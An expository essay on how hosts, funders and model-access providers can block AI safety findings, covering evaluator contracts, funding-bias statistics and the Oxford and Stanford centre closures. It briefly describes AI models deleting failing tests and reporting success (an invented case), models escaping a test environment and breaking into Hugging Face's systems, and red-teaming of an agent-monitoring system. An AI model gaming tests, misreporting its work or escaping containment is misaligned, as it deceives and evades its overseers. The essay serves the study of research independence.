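# Where AI safety research is hosted, and whether it can publish findings against its funders and hosts

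## What hosts, funders and access providers can stop

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it tests whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, whether it misleads the people who supervise it, or whether its safeguards hold. A large part of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Researchers outside the labs need a legal home, money and, often, access to a company's unreleased models or internal records. They seldom own any of these, so whoever supplies one can withdraw it. Suppliers are most tempted to do so after an adverse finding, a result that harms their interests or reputation.

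### Why outsiders study the labs' models

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites a figure that companies, rather than universities, produced 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. The companies also keep most of the records of how they built and tested those models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts part of this, explaining that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It offers outside evaluators deep access instead.

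*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the profit motive leads companies to do little research on harms from products already in use, and cites lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. This is plausible but unproven, because lawsuits are poor evidence of what a company studied in private. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a manager at a nonprofit complains that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust, and that people trust it because the labs employ the best scientists.

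In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But METR was able to do this because Anthropic had given it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

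### Three roles, and who holds them

The host is the organisation that employs the researchers or is their legal home. The funder pays for the work. The access provider is the company that gives researchers access to models, data or staff that the public doesn't have. One organisation can fill two or all three of these roles.

In an invented case, five researchers test whether AI coding agents hide their own mistakes. They find that in 4 percent of its tasks, an unreleased model from a company called Norvane deletes failing tests and then reports success. Norvane would prefer that nobody read the finding before the model launches.

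If a university employs the five researchers, a foundation pays them and Norvane supplies only the model, Norvane can cut off the model but do little else. The researchers keep their salaries and the results they already have. If Norvane also pays the salaries, through a grant to the university, it can cut off both the model and next year's wages with one decision, though the university still employs the group and can defend the paper. If Norvane hires all five, they will probably see more of the model than they did from outside, but they will need Norvane's permission to publish anything about it.

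When the host, funder and access provider are separate bodies, any one of them can halt the work for reasons unrelated to the finding. For example, a foundation may change its priorities, or a university may want its offices back. But the separation also means that the body with the strongest motive to suppress the result does not control every means of suppressing it.

Roles overlap in real projects, sometimes without the participants' knowledge. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the funding or the access, and both became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This did damage without anyone having to suppress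 a result, because until that day people judging the benchmark could not take OpenAI's involvement into account.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing clinical trial plans, recommends naming the trial's sponsor (roughly, its host) and funders, and describing any authority they have over the design, analysis and reporting. It also treats free drugs, equipment and services as indirect funding. Free access to a model is the nearest equivalent in AI research, so a group that takes no money from a company may still depend on its goodwill.

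### The kinds of host

- A university employs researchers alongside its teaching and has traditions of academic freedom. Tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only on narrow grounds, protects some professors, but the staff of a research centre often work on fixed-term contracts without it.
- A think tank produces research meant to influence public policy. Its staff rarely have tenure, and its leadership usually decides what appears under its name.
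- An independent nonprofit has its own board and exists for the research or for a cause that the research serves. It can decide for itself what to publish, and it has to find its own money.
- A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and takes legal responsibility for a project that is not itself a charity. The project can start work quickly, but the sponsor holds the bank account and signs the contracts.
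- A company-funded centre draws most of its budget from companies with a stake in what it studies. It may sit inside a university or stand alone, so its legal independence can be real while its finances depend on an interested party.

### Ways to stop or weaken a finding

A host can freeze a group's hiring or fundraising without disputing any particular paper. People who leave aren't replaced, and the money runs down. Oxford's philosophy faculty imposed such a freeze on its Future of Humanity Institute in the years before the institute closed in 2024. A host can also let a fixed-term contract lapse, as Stanford did with a leading researcher at its Internet Observatory, and it may never have to explain why.

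A funder can decline to renew a grant. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a study of how people interact with AI never took place because a major grant fell through. The proposal was complete, with a budget of about $300,000. Nothing suggests that the funder feared the result, but outsiders would have seen the same outcome if it had. Governments can also withhold funding, and Chesterman and Loy describe recent American research funding as a weapon for enforcing ideological compliance on universities.

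Funders can also shape findings before any work begins. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for the practice of funding only scientists whose views and methods already suit an industry, then not interfering with their work. Every resulting paper may be honest, but research that would have reached different conclusions has no budget.

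Contracts can give a company a veto (the right to prevent publication) or a redaction right (the right to remove specified information before publication). In autumn 2026, these terms were in dispute for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised such evaluators editorial freedom in September. But two unnamed people told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), says both insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

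Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work, which in effect lets it veto them. OpenAI replied that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

Even a redaction made in good faith can remove an essential part of a finding. Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to show about a model's risk. For example, a description of how a monitoring system works may be both a trade secret and the proof that the system fails. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

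Access providers can stop research by ending access or pricing it out of reach. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that the social media company X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Some academics depend on the free versions of commercial AI models, which companies can restrict or withdraw at any time. Perhaps more often, a company grants only limited access. In July and August 2026, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could still report what they found, but these limits meant from the start that they could not answer some questions.

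Researchers can also face legal costs. After the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate published a study showing a rise in hate speech on Twitter under Elon Musk's ownership, Musk's company sued the center. Research on AI products can carry a similar risk, because testing a product sometimes involves posing as an ordinary customer. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes laws against misrepresentation that can apply to such work, and notes that people studying generative AI have begun to receive threats like those social media researchers received earlier. The US Department of Justice has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under one such law, but the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Defending a suit costs money even when the defendant wins, so it matters a good deal whether the host has lawyers and is willing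 to use them.

Hosts, funders and access providers can stop a finding without doing anything, because researchers who expect to lose access or a job may censor themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that some social media researchers hold back work based on data they collected independently because they fear losing the official data feed. The pressure is presumably stronger inside a company that is host, funder and access provider at once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had quit over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR.

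### Why suppression is hard to see

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published public health trials about seven kinds of pressure from funders, ranging from reluctance to publish to attempts to discredit the research team. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one. Half the researchers in the sample never replied to the survey. The true share would be 59 percent if all of them had experienced such pressure, and 9 percent if none had. Even that range leaves out the worst cases, because the survey covered only published trials and so missed any that a funder had completely suppressed. No researcher with industry or philanthropic money reported any pressure, but the sample was small, so this is weak reassurance about such funders.

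It is just as easy to blame a finding for a closure it didn't cause. Research groups often close because a grant ended, a director left or a university reorganised its departments, and this can also happen to a group whose findings recently annoyed somebody powerful. To blame the finding, one has to know whether the group would have closed without it.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 has the same difficulty. The company dismissed three safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three published a letter and that OpenAI answered with a memo to staff and a public statement. The company alleges a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), while the researchers warn that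 safety workers will now be afraid to raise concerns. They could both be right, because a dismissal with a legitimate cause can still frighten the people who remain. Neither the timing nor the subject of the investigation shows why the three were dismissed.

### Strong and weak evidence

The best evidence that someone stopped a finding is emails, minutes or marked-up drafts that record who asked for a change and when, especially if they predate the dispute. Contract terms are nearly as useful, but they show only what a party could do, whether or not it did so. An unused veto still matters, since researchers who know about it will plan around it. Such terms are hard to find because, as Brundage and colleagues note, access contracts between labs and assessors are rarely public.

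Accounts from both sides of a dispute are much more useful than an account from one, because claims that both accept are fairly safe. In the dispute over embedded evaluators, Anthropic confirmed its right to sign off reports by new firms and OpenAI confirmed that it removes details, so the companies do have some control. The claims about how much control they wanted come from anonymous sources.

The strongest evidence that an arrangement allows adverse findings to be published is a case where an organisation published one and is known to have suffered for it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its study and was sued over it, so neither its host nor its funders had stopped the work. This case only shows how one organisation responded to one level of pressure, and a heavier threat might have led to a different result.

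A funding tie alone is weak evidence that the funder influenced the research. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting the results of medical trials, reproduces two model disclosures. In one, the funders had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. In the other, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. A reader who saw only the funders' names could not tell these arrangements apart. Statistical studies can test whether funding shifts results on average across many papers, but not whether it changed the results of a particular one.

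That is a reason to ask researchers for more detail about their ties, but they often give less. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its money or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta as a funder. We can't calculate a rate of concealment from these figures because one counts people and the other counts papers, but they also found many cases of academics leaving out such ties.

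## How to test whether funding changes findings

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the main method medical researchers have used since the mid-1990s to test for the influence of company money. They group the clinical trials in an area of medicine by who paid for them, then compare how often each group favours the product. This measures the effect of company funding much as a trial measures the effect of a drug. The method suits medicine because most trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare.

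Researchers usually measure this with the risk ratio, which is the share of company-funded studies with a favourable outcome divided by the same share among other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, covers 19 studies with some company money and 28 without. Conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 (94.7 percent) and 21 of the 28 (75 percent). Dividing 94.7 by 75 gives a risk ratio of 1.26. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.99 to 1.60. It just includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

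In the same review, the studies without company funding measured larger benefits, even though their authors were less likely to endorse the drug. A study's conclusions can differ from its results, so a good comparison scores the two separately.

### The Cochrane review

In 2017, Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Its literature search ended in 2015, but the 2017 version was still current in August 2026, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites its figures.

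| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that company-sponsored studies could be much less likely than others to report favourable results on harms, or nearly three times as likely. This seriously limits how well the figures apply to AI safety, where most of the research is about harms.

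If half of all independent studies of a product reach a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 means that 67 percent of company-sponsored studies do, and the ratio's interval gives a range of about 60 to 76 percent. That is 17 more favourable studies in every 100. Even if bias explained all 17, the other 50 would have been favourable anyway, so the ratio is weak evidence about any single paper. The ratio also can't apply to every baseline, because if 80 percent of independent studies were favourable, it would give an impossible 107 percent for sponsored ones.

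Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which can be much larger than the risk ratio for the same data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92.1 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 percent of those with mixed funding. The risk ratio is 1.15. The odds (favourable trials divided by unfavourable ones) are 279 to 24 in the first group and 85 to 21 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.9.

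In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled medical meta-studies from 1998 to 2023 and found that sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely to report significant findings that benefit the sponsor, a figure similar to Cochrane's. In observational studies, where researchers analyse what happened without assigning treatments, the odds of such findings were 22.4 times higher with sponsorship. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, probably because observational work leaves more choices to the analyst. Much testing of AI models also leaves researchers to choose the tasks, prompts and scoring, so the randomised-trial figures may understate how much funding affects its findings.

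A study can miss a funding effect because it has too little data. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found positive main outcomes in 46.9 percent of industry-funded trials and 37.3 percent of unfunded ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the ratio between those percentages is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's 1.27 for results, so the review could not distinguish a typical sponsorship effect from none.

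### Ruling out other explanations

Cochrane checked whether sponsored studies report more favorable results because they are less rigorous. It found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which means hiding who receives which treatment. In a University of Sydney (2017) announcement, review co-author Lisa Bero said there was no validated way to detect the subtle biases that remain.

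Funding may affect findings through choices that look reasonable one at a time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in several studies involving Meta. A study of benefits to well-being accepted findings with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in ten. A study of the 2020 US election found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the finding as not significant, although it would have met the well-being study's standard. The correction is good practice, so neither study did anything improper, but the difference in standards made benefits easier to establish than harms.

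Selection is harder to deal with, because a company may pay for trials of drugs it already has reason to think are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials in which different funders tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its drug Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

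Across Oostrom's whole dataset, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little of this gap. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and adding the unpublished trials removed most of the gap. The gap was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered publicly before starting. Oostrom also found that companies tested better drugs and chose weaker competitors, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded trials mixes selection with bias. The study covers only psychiatric drugs, but it is unusually good evidence that unfavorable results existed and went unpublished.

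### What studies of technology research have measured

Independent researchers can run their own trial of an approved drug, but in technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue, companies control the data as well as much of the money. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. The dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences, and no one discovered this until several papers had come out. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against. A study that relies on company data is not a clean comparison for company-funded work, even if its authors took no company money. Where a company shares nothing, there may be no independent study to compare.

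Researchers have mostly counted ties, topics and citations. In an early example, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla likened technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. They looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Counting past jobs and student funding as well, 32 of the 33 had ties to these companies. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16.

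These figures show how common the money was, but not that companies targeted ethicists. Among all AI professors with known funding in the same departments, 48 of 83 had received such money, also 58 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, and they did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for industry ties that authors had left out. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a reader could find a tie in only 20 percent of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one of these ties. This broad definition includes having written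 a paper with a company's employee, and it counts a tie to Google even if the paper is about Facebook.

They also found that ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This would suit companies that prefer to blame users rather than product design. But the data can't show whether companies changed researchers' interests or funded people who already had those interests. The study also doesn't show whether researchers with ties reach different findings on the same topic, which is what the medical comparisons measure.

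*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

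Some of the paper's other numbers are less reliable than they look. It reports that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. It calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. It doesn't grow in proportion to a group's size, so dividing by the number of papers inflates the percentages for small groups. The paper also interprets a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as 13.3 percent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 percent. The "insularity" in the title is real but modest, and papers with other funding or none cite papers in their own category even more.

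In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked 58,687 papers on language processing for authors with company affiliations. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one such author, and by 2024 the share was above a third. They count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not the author acts on it.

None of this shows that findings were suppressed. Company-funded papers could attract more citations because the researchers are better or have more computing power, or because the papers introduce widely used software. A company's choice of topics also isn't evidence that anyone stopped a finding.

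### A comparison for AI safety

AI safety research appears to have no equivalent of the Cochrane comparison. Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field about their methods and the barriers they face, but did not compare findings by funder. A proper test would need funded and unfunded groups to have studied the same question, which would be the counterpart of Oostrom's pairs of drugs. For example, both groups might have tested whether the safeguards of one version of a model resist a particular kind of attack. The comparison would work best for public models, which both groups can test, but limiting it to those would leave out the unreleased models and internal records that companies guard most closely.

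The analysts would have to decide beforehand which findings count as favourable to a funder. This is fairly obvious with a drug, but less so with AI. A report that a model is very good at finding security holes could embarrass a company's safety team and help its sales team, while a report that a rival's model is unsafe favours the company that funded it. A foundation that exists to reduce AI risk might welcome alarming results more than reassuring ones, so the analysts should record foundations' interests as well as companies'.

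*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* offers a template for classifying AI safety papers. It classified the conclusions of 500 studies as favourable, mixed or unfavourable to eating meat, and separately recorded funding, author affiliations and declared conflicts. Industry ties were unclear for 99 studies. An AI version would also record free model access, computing credits and past employment. The people classifying the conclusions should not know who funded each paper.

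Hidden ties would make any real effect look smaller. Suppose 67 of 100 papers with ties are favourable, compared with 50 of 100 independent papers. If the ties are hidden for half of the first group, analysts will count those papers as independent, which raises the favourable share of the independent group to about 56 percent and lowers the risk ratio from 1.34 to 1.20. This worry is realistic, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors, they found that public data revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them.

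Since unpublished trials explained most of Oostrom's gap, an AI study would also need a list of projects that researchers started but never published. Medicine has public registries of trials, but journals that publish technology research don't usually require registration, so funders and labs would have to supply the list. Bosten and Kleinberg also suggest comparing the same authors before and after they join a company. This addresses the objection that companies pick a different sort of researcher, although a new job also changes the topics someone works on and the models they can use.

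A study would need about 130 papers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 50 and 67 percent at the usual significance level. Few questions in AI safety are likely to have that many papers, so analysts would have to pool several questions and compare papers within each one.

### The case against inferring bias from funding

People on every side of these disputes infer bias from money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) alleges that five of an AI policy paper's seventeen authors had undisclosed company affiliations, and calls this a red flag. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google questioned a campaign group's research because Oracle, another technology company, funds the group. In both cases the tie is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the work contains errors.

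One objection to the inference is that company money may go to stronger groups. In the hand surgery review, industry-funded trials appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. A lab might also hire outside testers only after its own tests suggest that a safeguard works, in which case their favourable report would be honest. In medicine, Oostrom's comparison answers much of this objection, because a gap remains when different funders test the same drugs. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety, so the objection still stands there.

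Another objection is that readers can discount findings themselves when they know about a tie. Barrios and colleagues showed economists and members of the US public descriptions of research findings, then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust in the findings fell by 28 percent on average. The researchers estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39 percent less to readers than an identical one without it, after adjusting for readers' existing suspicion that some papers have conflicts. The real effect may be smaller, because participants knew the survey was about conflicts of interest.

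If readers discount funded work this heavily, they penalize honest researchers with company money for a bias those researchers may not have. But readers can only discount work for ties that authors disclose, and more than half of the social media papers with ties did not disclose them. Readers also can't adjust for studies that were never published.

A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced respondents' trust by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. Control over the paper mattered more than the size of the fee. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12 percent when the company gave up that right.

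## Universities: what they protect and how their centres close

Universities seldom ask to approve what their researchers publish, which is much of their appeal as hosts for AI safety research. But they also employ the researchers and handle their money. In 2024 this control affected staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Stanford's Internet Observatory, though neither university said it disliked the research.

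### How a centre fits into a university

A university research centre usually has no legal existence of its own, so it can't sign a contract or open a bank account. The university employs the staff and receives the grants, and one of its departments does most of the administration. For the Future of Humanity Institute, that department was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

The department normally has to agree to each new post. Sandberg (2024), one of the Future of Humanity Institute's first researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. In the early years this favoured candidates whose work other academics would recognise. Later, the institute found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy.

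Money also passes through several offices. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account within the faculty, an amount of work that an administrator jokingly made into a unit called "the Oxford".

The grounds for dismissing a tenured professor vary by country. The usual American standard, from a 1940 statement by associations of professors and colleges, allows dismissal only for adequate cause or in a financial emergency. An unwelcome finding is not adequate cause. In Britain, the Education Reform Act 1988 ended this kind of tenure for new appointments by letting universities make academics redundant, but it also protects academics' freedom to express unpopular opinions.

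Tenure protects a professor's job, but it doesn't oblige the university to hire assistants, accept a grant or provide an office. This matters for AI safety research because a professor usually needs engineers to test a large model.

Those engineers tend to have fixed-term contracts, because universities are reluctant to promise a permanent salary to someone paid from a three-year grant. British law treats not renewing such a contract as a dismissal and gives longer-serving staff some rights, but the end of the funding is normally an acceptable reason for dismissal.

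The Future of Humanity Institute chose to hire researchers on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that it was almost impossible to fire anyone at Oxford, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people. It extended their contracts in perhaps 30 percent of cases. The director could let go of researchers who didn't fit, but the faculty could also empty the institute by waiting for contracts to expire.

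Many American universities also require a faculty member to lead each funded project. A centre whose director is not a professor therefore needs a professor to sponsor it. Harvard cited the lack of such a sponsor when it ended Joan Donovan's project on online misinformation.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. It studied threats to humanity's survival, and AI safety became a major part of its work after about 2010. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. The reinsurance company Amlin provided about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016, in return for research on the risks of insurers all relying on the same models.

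The institute found money much more easily after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff.

The institute never spent a large part of that donation. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its later decision to stop the institute from hiring. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history published in November 2024, that the institute had outgrown the faculty responsible for it. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

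In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, though it allowed occasional exceptions after negotiation. A freeze badly damages a group whose staff are on short contracts. A researcher who signed a three-year contract just before this one began would have reached the end of it in late 2023.

People started to leave well before then. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, left Oxford in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for junior researchers, resigned that August. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month, and the faculty sent a part-time replacement.

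The institute's senior staff asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Former staff say that this was poorly received. Senior staff also considered hiring a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these changes happened, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford. Some suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the move to Physics, but Ough offers no evidence for this.

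In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email containing a racist claim about intelligence. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. When his colleagues asked about the institute's future, the university refused to discuss it with anyone except Bostrom, the director, who was still suspended. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

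A few months later the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that the institute was closing when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. Oxford shut the institute on 16 April.

### Why it closed

Oxford has never explained the decision in detail. When Ough sent the university a list of questions, it replied with the statement it had issued at the closure, whose only explanation was a regular review of how best to organise research. In the statement, Oxford also praised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. In its farewell notice, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

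Almost all the detail comes from people who worked at the institute, and Sandberg warns that his history is not free of bias. But they also criticise themselves, and those parts are easier to believe. Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take what it said. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, which somebody passed to the faculty, complained that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university.

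The offences that Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They also forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. The SIM card is very unlikely to be why the institute was closed, but it might well have counted against the institute if the faculty was already tired of hosting it.

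Lack of money can't explain the closure, since the institute had millions it was unable to spend. The freeze began more than two years before the 1996 email became public, so the email can't explain it. The email could still have influenced the final decision, but when Bostrom asked, the university said it had not.

Perhaps the philosophers disliked the subject or effective altruism, the evidence-based giving movement to which the institute had close ties. But the Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the future, was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote. It was a more conventional academic body, though, so we can't tell from its survival whether the faculty objected to the closed institute's conduct or to its style of research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the closed institute, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals,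 while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world.

Oxford's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and its grants and visitors must have made a lot of work for a small office. But a move to Physics would have relieved philosophy of that work, and it's unclear why the move failed. The most likely explanation is a poor fit that both sides made worse, although Oxford's internal records could show otherwise.

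Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes Oxford objecting to a particular finding, and former staff had good reason to mention it if it had happened. The institute kept producing policy work during the freeze, including contributions to a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. The dispute is not evidence that Oxford suppressed a result.

The dispute still prevented some research. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project at the institute that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts worldwide and further into the future. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The project never made the extended forecasts, although nobody was trying to hide its findings.

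### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse online platforms. In December 2023 it reported finding links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train AI image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the images, and the nonprofit that compiled the dataset took it offline.

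The Observatory's troubles came from its work on elections. In 2020 it joined the University of Washington and others in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting. Analysts logged each rumour and sometimes reported it to the platform that carried it. DiResta, the Observatory's former research manager, writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that the platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the reports. A second, smaller project covered rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

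According to DiResta, the campaign against this work began in late 2022 with Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official who had started a blog called the Foundation for Freedom Online. Benz claimed that the partnership had caused 22 million tweets to be censored. DiResta replies that the number came from a post-election analysis that simply counted the tweets in the most viral rumours.

A House subcommittee led by the Republican Jim Jordan then demanded documents from Stanford and other universities. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the committee included students in its demands and published their names. Conservative groups also sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students.

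Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let the contracts of DiResta and at least one other member of the eight-person team expire, and told others to look for new jobs. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* also notes that the Election Integrity Partnership had announced it would not work on the 2024 or later elections.

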